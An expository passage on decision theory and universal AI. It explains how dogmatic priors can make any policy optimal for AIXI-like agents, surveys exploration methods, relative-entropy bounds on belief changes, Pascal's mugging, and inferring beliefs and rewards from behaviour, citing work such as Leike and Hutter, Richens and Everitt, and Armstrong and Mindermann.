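The walker can use this prior to justify a policy that no prior over the weather could. She carries her umbrella under clear skies and leaves it at home under dark ones, even though she accepts that rain is more likely under dark skies. Dividing the utilities in the umbrella table by 10 gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With the same chances of rain and dark skies as before, her policy earns 0.5 on the 62% of mornings that are clear, 1 on the 14% that are dark but dry, and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.45. The reverse policy would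 average 0.75. But if she thinks with 91% probability that one departure from her policy would reduce every later reward to 0, the reverse policy is worth at most 0.091 to her.

The walker can live like this for decades and still forecast the weather well. AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the truth while it follows that policy, and the walker similarly learns that about 63% of dark mornings turn wet. She has often left the umbrella at home under a dark sky without disaster. She is wrong only about what would happen if she left it at home under a clear sky or carried it under a dark one, which she never does.

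*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a second version of the proof in which every environment has its own punishing twin. The twins together have weight 1 − ε and the original mixture has weight ε, or 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. This version also works when the prior covers a class of environments that doesn't include the mixture.

### What an agent can imitate

Two corollaries extend the theorem from single actions to whole lifetimes. For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which every optimal policy earns within ε of what π earns in any environment, measured from the start. Because later rewards are discounted, the agent only has to copy π for a limited time. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the rewards after the first 459 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so copying π for 459 steps is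 enough to come within 0.01 of what it earns. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has positive expected value under ξ after each of them, so some threshold is low enough for the dogmatic prior to work after all of them.

The other corollary is about agents with a finite lifetime, which care about nothing after step *m*. For any policy π, there is a universal mixture under which π's action is the only optimal one after every history up to step *m* that is consistent with π. The policy need not be computable, since a program can store its first *m* steps in a table.

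Both results concern histories that π itself could produce. A policy also specifies what to do after mistakes it never makes, and the dogmatic prior doesn't ensure that the agent follows those instructions. If the walker once left her umbrella at home under a clear sky and stayed comfortable, she would know that she wasn't in the punishing environment, and she would then act on the original mixture.

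The lifetime results are stronger in one respect than the result for a single choice, because the agent must give every computable environment some weight and update on everything it sees.

### A prior that makes every policy optimal

Each policy requires its own dogmatic prior, under which it is the only optimal policy. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, a single universal prior under which all policies are optimal.

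Suppose an agent lives for *m* steps and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, at each step. It believes that a hidden list of *m* fair coin tosses determines which action the environment responds to. On heads, the environment responds to the action the agent took, and on tails, it responds to the other one. The environment in effect receives a random action whatever the agent does. The agent may work out afterwards how a particular coin landed, but it can't use that to predict the next one, so all policies have the same expected reward.

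This tie comes entirely from the agent's beliefs. The agent still prefers a reward of 1 to a reward of 0, unlike one that is indifferent because it gives every outcome the same utility. However, the construction depends on *m*, because the machine that defines the prior has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. If the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

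### Pareto optimality

An observer might look for policies that are bad under any prior, instead of judging them by a single one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is the same as not being weakly dominated, with environments in place of states. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to count in its favor.

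Leike and Hutter proved that every policy π is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy does better than π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history that both can reach. Some environment in the class reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to store one history and one action. The other policy does worse than π there, so it can't be at least as good as π in every environment.

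A policy of pressing the same button forever passes this test, just as AIXI does. This result alone doesn't provide a belief that makes the policy best, because the link between weak dominance and beliefs can fail when there are infinitely many options, but the dogmatic prior provides one directly.

The same problem affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its expected value under a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score under its own prior. Under other priors, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its actions depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

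### Where the threat stops working

The dogmatic prior keeps an agent following π only while she expects enough value from it. Suppose the walker never carries an umbrella and lives where it rains every day. She earns 0 each day, and as she learns this, the value she expects from her policy eventually falls below any threshold fixed in advance. She then has almost nothing to lose by trying something else, and the theorem no longer implies that she will stick to her policy.

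A dogmatic prior can still make AIXI follow a mediocre policy. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. One such policy gets only every third bit right, earning an average of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. Similarly, an agent choosing among slot machines can stay forever with any machine that pays something on average. An agent that cares only about its next reward does succeed at predicting bits, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

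An observer can also rule out permanent punishment. Suppose the agent is sure that its environment has finitely many states, that it can always get from any state to any other, and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, its policy converges to the best policy, whatever weights its prior gives to these environments. It can explore them thoroughly because exploring takes up a shrinking part of the future it cares about. If the agent never looks further ahead than some fixed distance, a dogmatic prior can still trap it.

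### Is there a natural prior?

The most obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody would choose such a prior. With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment must have ten times the weight of the entire original mixture. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their priors are unnatural, and they hope their results will help in the search for a natural machine.

That search has been hard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, favoring machines that the current one could simulate with a short program. He looked for a stable distribution over where one would end up, but no such distribution exists.

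Another proposal is to fix a reference machine and admit only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with few extra bits. At ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most four extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the reference machine needs a description of π and ε, plus a description of itself. A limit on extra bits can therefore exclude complicated dogmas, but a simple one such as "always press the left button" adds very little. The proposal also assumes that the reference machine is itself a natural choice, which was the original question.

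Laurent Orseau proved that for every universal prior, however natural, there is some environment in which AIXI stays well short of the best policy forever. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while exploring takes many steps that give no reward and never seems to lead to anything better. AIXI eventually stops exploring. If the environment later changes so that exploring would lead to a reward of 1 at every step, AIXI never finds out and keeps getting 1/2. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. It doesn't make every policy reachable under every prior, but it shows that an agent's early assumptions can survive a lifetime of evidence even when nobody chose the prior to protect them.

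### Agents that explore on purpose

One remedy for too little exploration is BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed in 2013. It estimates how much it could learn about its environment by exploring. When the estimate is above a threshold that falls over time, the agent explores for a while in the way it expects to learn the most from. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step. If the distance it looks ahead grows slowly enough, its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment its prior covers.

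An agent that uses Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores less deliberately. It draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value also goes to zero.

This breaks the dogmatic prior. In the version with punishing twins and ε = 0.1, each draw has a 10% chance of coming from the original mixture. If the best policy for every environment in that mixture departs from π, the chance that the agent is still following π after 20 draws is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Once the agent departs from π and nothing terrible happens, it rejects all the punishing twins at once.

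But an agent that samples in this way isn't maximizing expected utility. When it departs from π, it takes an action that it believes is worse than following π. Thompson sampling and BayesExp are different rules for choosing actions, so they don't remove any policy from the reachable set. Someone who wants an agent to escape its prior has to give up expected utility maximization at some steps.

Thompson sampling can earn much less than an agent that never explores. Leike describes a set of 101 slot machines in which the first always pays 0.999, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 plays, an agent that stays with the first machine loses 0.1 compared with the best possible result. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

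Exploration can also do permanent damage. Suppose one lever leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't avoid the risk of getting 0 forever. Once it has pulled the wrong lever, all its actions are equally good, so in the limit it counts as optimal. Leike concludes, in a formulation Toby Ord suggested, that in environments with such traps an agent either gets caught in one or isn't asymptotically optimal. If the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the agent discounts the future suitably, Thompson sampling's average loss per step goes to zero.

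### Work since 2025

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extended the problem to groups in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They proved that in any environment with several agents, any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. An agent can be wrong only about what would happen if it deviated from its policy, which it never does.

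The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study also predict their own actions, which can make a dogmatic belief harder to escape. Such an agent can treat its own departure as evidence that it has been in a low-reward world all along, even if it doesn't think the departure would cause a punishment. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to these agents, but they note that its randomness can also lead an agent to disable itself. They regard safe exploration as an open problem.

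*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that learns to act well in general environments by predicting the total reward that will follow each action, without building a model of its environment. If one of its hypotheses is true, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value. All earlier agents with comparable guarantees relied on models of the environment, as does AIXI.

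Other researchers have tried to make caution useful. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on slot machines in a world that may be safe or contain traps. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns none and judges each action by its lowest expected reward across the two kinds of world, much like the cautious agents that prefer bag A in Ellsberg's experiment. When the world was fairly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost substantially more reward than the Bayesian ones.

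In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) go further and deliberately make a version of AIXI averse to unfamiliar plans. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward far below zero. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 at every step and believes the worst possible reward is −9. A new plan could improve its reward by at most 0.1 per step, so the agent keeps its current plan if it believes the new one has more than a 1% chance of leading to −9 forever.

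Such an agent would never explore by itself, so it sometimes hands control to trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs. It does this at random times, which become rarer, and whenever its own prospects look poor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and that a simple kind of event can happen for the first time only while a mentor is in control. They argue that no agent can guarantee safety in fully general environments without some outside guidance of this kind.

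## How far beliefs must move and what competence rules out

A dogmatic belief can justify almost any way of life, but an observer may still want to know how strange the belief has to be. If a tiny change to a sensible belief would justify a choice, the observer has little reason to doubt that the agent is maximizing the given utility. There is more reason for doubt when only a drastic change would justify it.

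### How much probability has to move

Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and option *a* beats option *b* by a margin *m* under some belief *p*. Let *d*(*s*) be the utility of *a* minus the utility of *b* in state *s*, which lies between −1 and 1. Moving an amount *t* of probability between states lowers the average of *d* by at most 2*t*. The largest drop comes from taking probability from a state where *a* is perfect and *b* worthless and giving it to a state where the reverse holds. The average must fall from *m* to zero before *b* can win, so

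$$t\ \ge\ \frac{m}{2}$$

An agent can bet on either side of a match, where winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If it gives side 1 a 60% chance, it values the bets at 0.6 and 0.4, a margin of 0.2. At least 0.1 of the probability must move to close that margin, and here 0.1 is just enough, because it leaves each side at 50%.

Beliefs must often move further than the formula's minimum. The walker who puts rain at 20% has an expected utility of 0.8 from leaving her umbrella at home and 0.5 from carrying it. The formula gives a minimum of 0.15, but her chance of rain must rise by 0.3 before she should carry the umbrella, because carrying it never has the best or worst possible utility. No change in beliefs can make a strictly dominated option rational.

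One can also measure the change by relative entropy, which compares the original belief *p* with a new belief *q*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Pinsker's inequality implies that the relative entropy is at least 2*t*², where *t* is the amount of probability that has moved. Since *t* is at least half the margin *m*, the relative entropy is at least *m*²/2. For a margin of 0.2, this bound is 0.02, and moving from 60% to 50% gives a relative entropy of 0.0201.

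Relative entropy measures how quickly data generated by one model reveal that another is wrong, as *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) explains. If side 1 really wins 60% of matches, it takes about 150 matches for the results to favor 60% over 50% by 20 to 1. If the true chance is 55%, a margin of 0.1, it takes about 600. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of matches needed to expose the mistaken belief, so a long record of slightly bad choices is easy to excuse.

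The same paper studies an investor who has a best estimate but treats every model within some relative entropy of it as plausible, and chooses whatever does best under the worst of them. It proves that this investor acts like one who believes the worst-case model. For example, an investor who maximizes expected log wealth should stake 20% of it on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. If the limit on relative entropy is about 0.005, chances down to 55% are plausible, and the stake falls to 10%. If the limit is above 0.0204, an even chance is plausible and the investor doesn't bet. An observer can therefore explain this kind of caution by a pessimistic belief within that limit.

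### The price of a threat

A belief in punishment can be much less extreme than the dogmatic prior, whose threat had a weight of 91% because it had to protect policies worth barely more than 0.1. Suppose an agent's policy is worth *V*, and that departing from it could yield at most 1. The agent gives weight *w* to the possibility that any departure leads to zero reward forever. A departure is then worth at most 1 − *w*, so the agent should stay with its policy whenever

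$$w>1-V$$

If the policy is worth 0.9, any weight above 10% on the threat is enough, and if it is worth 0.99, just over 1% is enough. An agent that is already doing well has little to gain from changing its policy, so a mild suspicion that the threat is real can keep it from doing so.

The walker who carries her umbrella only under clear skies earns 0.45 on average, so the formula requires a weight above 55%. But she could earn at most 0.75 on average by reacting to the sky. If she knows this, the weight on the threat only has to satisfy 0.75(1 − *w*) < 0.45, so any weight above 40% is enough.

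This moves the belief further than the minimum of *m*/2, because a threat only makes the alternative look worse and doesn't make the current policy look better. Measured by relative entropy, though, the new belief stays close to the old one. Adding a threat of weight *w* gives a relative entropy of at most −ln(1 − *w*), which is about 0.105 for a weight of 10%. This limit covers the agent's whole life because the agent never tests the threat, whereas the mistaken belief about the matches adds 0.0201 with every match.

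### Stakes without a limit

The margin bound depends on utilities having a limited range. If they lie between 0 and *M* instead of 0 and 1, the minimum amount of probability that must move is *m*/(2*M*), which shrinks toward zero as *M* grows.

Suppose *a* beats *b* by *m*, and the agent now gives a small probability ε to a state in which *b* is better by *K*. The advantage of *a* becomes (1 − ε)*m* − ε*K*, so *b* wins if

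$$K>\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m}{\varepsilon}$$

With a margin of 0.2, a stake of 200,000 is enough at a probability of one in a million, and a stake of 200 billion is enough at one in a trillion. If utility has no upper limit and the agent may believe that *b* leads to any outcome, then for every positive ε there is a large enough stake. The amount of probability that must move therefore has no positive minimum, and *D*(*p*‖*q*) can be arbitrarily close to zero.

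Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous good in return, through powers you have no reason to believe in. If you answer that the chance is only one in a trillion, the stranger can promise more. You could refuse consistently if your probability fell faster than the promises grew, so that a promise ten times as large was less than a tenth as likely. But this is a restriction on your beliefs, which an observer who knows only your utilities can't assume.

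Bounding utility removes the problem. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, shifting one millionth of the probability can change the gap in expected utility between two options by at most two millionths, whatever the stranger promises. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's full set of axioms, including the seventh, already requires utility to be bounded.

The drawback of bounded utility is that the agent must eventually stop caring much about scale. Suppose its utility from saving *N* lives is *N*/(*N* + 1,000). Saving a million people is worth about 0.999001, and a 99.9% chance of saving a billion is worth about 0.998999, so the agent would rather save the million for certain. Raising the upper bound postpones this but weakens the protection against tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. If keeping your wallet is worth only a billionth of the whole utility range, a slightly greater than one-in-a-billion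 chance of a large enough payoff can still make you hand it over.

### Comparing beliefs with data

Economists usually measure beliefs against rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the frequencies that a long history of data would reveal. Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2020), in *Robust identification of investor beliefs*, drop this assumption and ask which beliefs could explain asset prices, given investors' preferences.

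Suppose a stock gains 20% or loses 10% each year, equally often in the data, and cash earns nothing. An investor with logarithmic utility keeps exactly her whole wealth in the stock, though she could borrow to buy more and would do so if she believed the data. Her choice is optimal if she believes the chance of a gain is 40%, because the expected marginal benefit of holding more stock, 0.4 × 0.2/1.2, then equals the expected marginal loss, 0.6 × 0.1/0.9. The relative entropy between her belief and the data is about 0.02 a year, so small that decades of returns would not clearly contradict her belief.

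If her utility were linear in money, only a chance of one-third would make her indifferent between the stock and cash, and the relative entropy would be about 0.057. When the utility function is fixed, her belief must account for the whole discrepancy between her choice and the data. An observer who assumes that she believes the data must instead attribute more risk aversion to her than logarithmic utility implies. Chen and colleagues point out that this is why researchers who assume rational expectations often infer an arguably extreme level of risk aversion.

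With two possible returns, only one belief fits. Real returns take many values and researchers observe only some assets, so infinitely many beliefs usually fit the same prices. Chen and colleagues look for the fitting belief with the smallest relative entropy, a measure of its distance from the data. Investors' beliefs must be at least that far from the data. They then allow a somewhat larger distance and calculate the highest and lowest forecasts of, for example, economic growth that fitting beliefs within that distance support. Surveys of investors can narrow this range.

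Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2024), in *Robust inference for moment condition models without rational expectations*, show that some popular measures of the distance between beliefs and data are poor at revealing distorted beliefs. One of these is equivalent to *D*(*p*‖*q*) with *p* as the data. Pascal's mugging helps explain why it performs poorly. Adding a tiny probability of an enormous payoff to a belief barely increases this distance, even when it changes every decision.

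One of the measures Chen and colleagues recommend is relative entropy in the reverse order, *D*(*q*‖*p*), which penalizes belief in very rare events more heavily. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ according to the data and one in a million according to the agent. The reverse measure is then about 27 times as large as the original, and it is infinite if the event has zero probability according to the data. The reverse measure restores a positive minimum for payoffs whose extreme values are rare enough.

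Where surveys record what people expect, researchers can test rational expectations more directly. Suppose half of all workers expect to earn $30,000, the other half expect $70,000, and everybody earns $50,000. The average forecast is right, but the workers can't all have rational expectations. If they did, those who expect $30,000 would earn that much on average. When expectations are rational, outcomes equal forecasts plus surprises that average to zero for each forecast, so outcomes must be at least as spread out as forecasts.

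In *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020) turn this into a test that works even when forecasts and outcomes come from different people. They prove that the forecasts could be rational given some information exactly when the distribution of outcomes is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution of forecasts, meaning that adding such surprises to the forecasts can produce the distribution of outcomes. They apply the test to American household heads' forecasts of their own earnings, collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

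The forecasts were not significantly biased on average, so a simple comparison of averages did not reject rational expectations. The full test rejected them at the 1% level. It also rejected them for people without a college degree, but not for people with one.

Such a test can still miss large errors. In one of their examples, 80% of people forecast correctly, while 10% are too pessimistic and 10% too optimistic by the same amount. If surprises in earnings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, the test detects these errors only when they reach about $17,550. Below that, an observer who doesn't know which forecast belongs to which outcome can still explain all the forecasts as rational.

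### What competence shows about beliefs

An observer can't tell from data on outcomes what an agent thinks would have happened if it had acted differently. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise without it. The sun always rises, so the tribe predicts perfectly and never has a reason to stop. The paper contrasts the tribe with a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and learned of his mistake when people began breeding them.

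One could expose the tribe's belief by changing its circumstances and seeing how well it copes. The idea applies to simpler systems too. Levine suggests wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns up whatever it controls, which now makes the room colder. To keep the room warm however it was rewired, a system would have to keep track of what each device does.

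Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model consists of a diagram of which variables influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for instance by setting it to a fixed value. The agent knows which intervention is in force and chooses a policy for it. Its regret is the expected utility of the best available policy minus that of the policy it chose.

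Suppose the observer knows the utility function, and the agent has no regret under a large family of interventions that includes interventions on every variable in the environment and random mixtures of them. In almost all decision problems of the kind the theorem covers, the agent's policies then determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose policies with low regret.

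### Two treatments

Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. To add numbers to this example, suppose an illness has two types. Treatment A cures 90% of type 1 patients and treatment B cures 60% of type 2 patients, but neither helps patients with the other type. The agent can't see which type a patient has, and its utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise.

An experimenter makes a share α of the patients type 1 and tells the agent what α is. A then cures 0.9α of all patients and B cures 0.6(1 − α). These are equal at α = 0.4, so a competent agent prescribes B when α is below 40% and A when it is above. An observer who sees the switch at 40% learns that the agent treats A as 1.5 times as effective against type 1 as B is against type 2.

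To find the actual cure rates, the experimenter needs a comparison with a known result. With probability *q* the patient has type 1, and otherwise the experimenter arranges for the patient to respond to B and not to A. A now works with probability 0.9*q* and B with probability 1 − *q*, so the agent switches treatments at *q* = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The experimenter can work backward from this value to the 90%. The proof by Richens and Everitt repeats this procedure for every variable that matters to the utility, solving one equation at a time.

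Suppose an observer attributes to the agent the belief that A cures only 30% of type 1 patients. With that belief, the agent would not switch to A until α reached two-thirds. When 65% of patients had type 1, it would prescribe B and cure 21% of all patients, though A would have cured 58.5%. An agent that cures more than 21% in that case can't be acting on the belief.

If the observer already knows that the agent puts B's cure rate at 60%, the limit on regret translates into a limit on what it can believe about A:

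| largest regret | where the agent can switch to A | belief about A's cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | α = 0.4 | 90% |
| 0.01 | α from 0.393 to 0.407 | 87.5% to 92.5% |
| 0.05 | α from 0.367 to 0.433 | 78% to 100% |

### What competence leaves open

The theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. The agent in the example may believe anything about its patients' eye color, as long as eye color has nothing to do with recovery. It may also be wrong about something that makes results more variable without changing their average, because that information wouldn't change the choices of an agent that maximizes expected utility. If the agent has some regret, weak causal connections can also go undetected.

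The tests must also be extremely thorough. Suppose the experimenters change the patients, the treatments and the diagnostic tools, but never cut off the electricity. The agent could believe that in a blackout every patient will die unless it prescribes B, and still pass every test. An observer can attribute almost any odd belief to the agent if the belief only concerns situations nobody has tested.

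Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables its utility depends on. The treatment example satisfies this assumption if we treat "would respond to A" and "would respond to B" as facts about the patient. Tasks in which an agent acts repeatedly and changes its surroundings violate the assumption, but Richens and Everitt expect that they can extend the theorem to such tasks.

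*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test for such tasks. The observer gives the agent many goals instead of changing the environment. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer, and its choice shows which it is more likely to manage. By varying such either-or goals, the observer can work out how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

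Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action really leads to some state with probability *P*, the value worked out from the agent's choices is off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent can handle 101 steps and achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1), the error in estimating a probability of 50% is at most about 7.5 percentage points. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate allows the same accuracy if it can handle 901 steps. But we can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that looks only one step ahead, even if it chooses perfectly.

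For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability being estimated. If an action leads to disaster with probability 0.1%, the error for the 101-step agent can be almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times that probability. Such an agent could think the disaster impossible, or several times as likely as it is. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent punishments.

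### Predicting choices in a new situation

An observer has usually seen an agent in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the agent maximizes a known utility and has correct beliefs about what each of its decisions leads to in the old environment. They calculate which decisions its beliefs could justify in the new environment.

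In the main example, an AI system chooses between a new treatment and an old one, and blood pressure affects how well each works. In the data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The new treatment works for all of these patients and the old one works for half. The system will now treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

For the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway, the results should stay the same. Nobody has seen what happens when the drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%, so either treatment might work for all of them or none:

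| | lowest possible cure rate | highest possible cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| new treatment | 40% | 100% |
| old treatment | 20% | 80% |

The system's preference for the new treatment, measured as the difference in expected cure rates, can therefore be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without any data it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The data narrow the range but don't determine which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that match the old data perfectly but imply opposite choices of treatment in the new situation.

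More overlap between the old and new situations would settle which treatment is better. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure, and the success rates among them were the same, the new treatment would have to be better. Seeing the system perform well in several environments also narrows the possibilities. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers the limiting case, in which the system has succeeded under every intervention.

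Small errors in the system's beliefs widen the range again. If up to 0.1 of the probability in its beliefs about the old environment may be misplaced, Bellot and colleagues estimate that the preference can be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.88.

Vague information about the new environment makes the system's preference much harder to predict. If the system learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, but not what, its preference can take any value from −1 to 1 however much data the observer has, and beliefs can justify either treatment.

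## Separating a planner from a reward

Observers often try to infer what an agent values from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward function, and a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behavior and looks for a reward function that explains it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people know what their actions lead to and choose well apart from random slips. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer the agent's values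 and how it pursues them at the same time.

### Policies, rewards and planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 for every action in every state. The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, so it includes the agent's reasoning, biases and beliefs. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. To make inferring the reward function as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works.

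Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. For example, the walker who carries her umbrella only under clear skies might want to stay dry, to get wet or to wear out her shoes. A planner that always returns "carry it under clear skies, leave it under dark ones" produces her behavior from any of these goals.

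Inverse reinforcement learning also has a milder version of this problem, which more data can often solve: several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes we know how the agent plans. If the planner can be anything, its behavior can be as arbitrary in the second environment as in the first.

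This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf, because a wrong guess about its rewards can lead to high regret, here a shortfall in total reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies robots that may observe false rewards. For every policy π,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \ge\ \frac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

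The proof uses the reward function with the widest gap between the best total *M* and the worst total *m*. A helper's policy that earns *v* has regret *M* − *v*. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the best total −*m* and the policy's total −*v*, so its regret becomes *v* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more.

Suppose a helper can heat or cool a house each hour, and the owner gets 1 for one of these and −1 for the other. Over ten hours, a helper that always heats has a regret of either 0 or 20. A helper that heats for five hours and cools for five has a regret of 10 either way. By the first theorem, a helper can't rule out either reward function by watching the owner, so no helper can guarantee a regret below 10.

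### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Theorems like these usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't happen here. They begin with three odd pairs that fit any policy π:

| pair | reward | planner |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*_π, 0) | always 0 | follows π whatever the reward |
| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
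| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

In the first pair, the walker wants nothing and acts by reflex. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does. In the third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

Negating both the planner and the reward in any other pair gives a fourth pair. The planner −*p*, defined by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), treats every reward function as its negative, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. If the walker's behavior fits someone who wants to stay dry and plans badly, it also fits someone who wants to get wet but plans, just as badly, as if they wanted to stay dry.

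Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair (*p*, *R*) by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying *p* to *R* in any compatible pair gives the policy π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three odd pairs. If those lines add at most *c* bits, each odd pair is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both *p* and *R* also changes the length by at most *c* bits.

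These steps are proofs once *c* and the programming language are fixed. The claim that *c* is small in every reasonable language is only semi-formal, because "reasonable" has no accepted definition here, just as "natural" had none for universal priors. For example, one could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the walker's true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ordinary languages can express the necessary steps briefly. This seems right, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop.

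They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the odd ones, partly because a realistic planner must specify exactly how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But such details also affect behavior, so they make the policy complex too. The conjecture therefore also depends on their argument that judgments about what counts as a mistake contain information that isn't in the policy. They point out that these judgments differ between cultures and people, and that one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions.

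If the conjecture is false, simplicity might help a little. Suppose the shortest description of the walker's behavior describes her actual wants and how she reasons about them. Each of the three odd pairs would then need that description plus a few extra lines. Under a prior that halves with each additional bit, a difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But the size of the difference depends on the language used for the descriptions, and a different language can even reverse it. The pair with both signs reversed is the hardest to exclude this way, since it adds only two minus signs.

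Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Adding running time to the measure doesn't exclude the reflex pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because in each odd pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but one can still build a new pair that acts by reflex in half of all situations and greedily in the rest.

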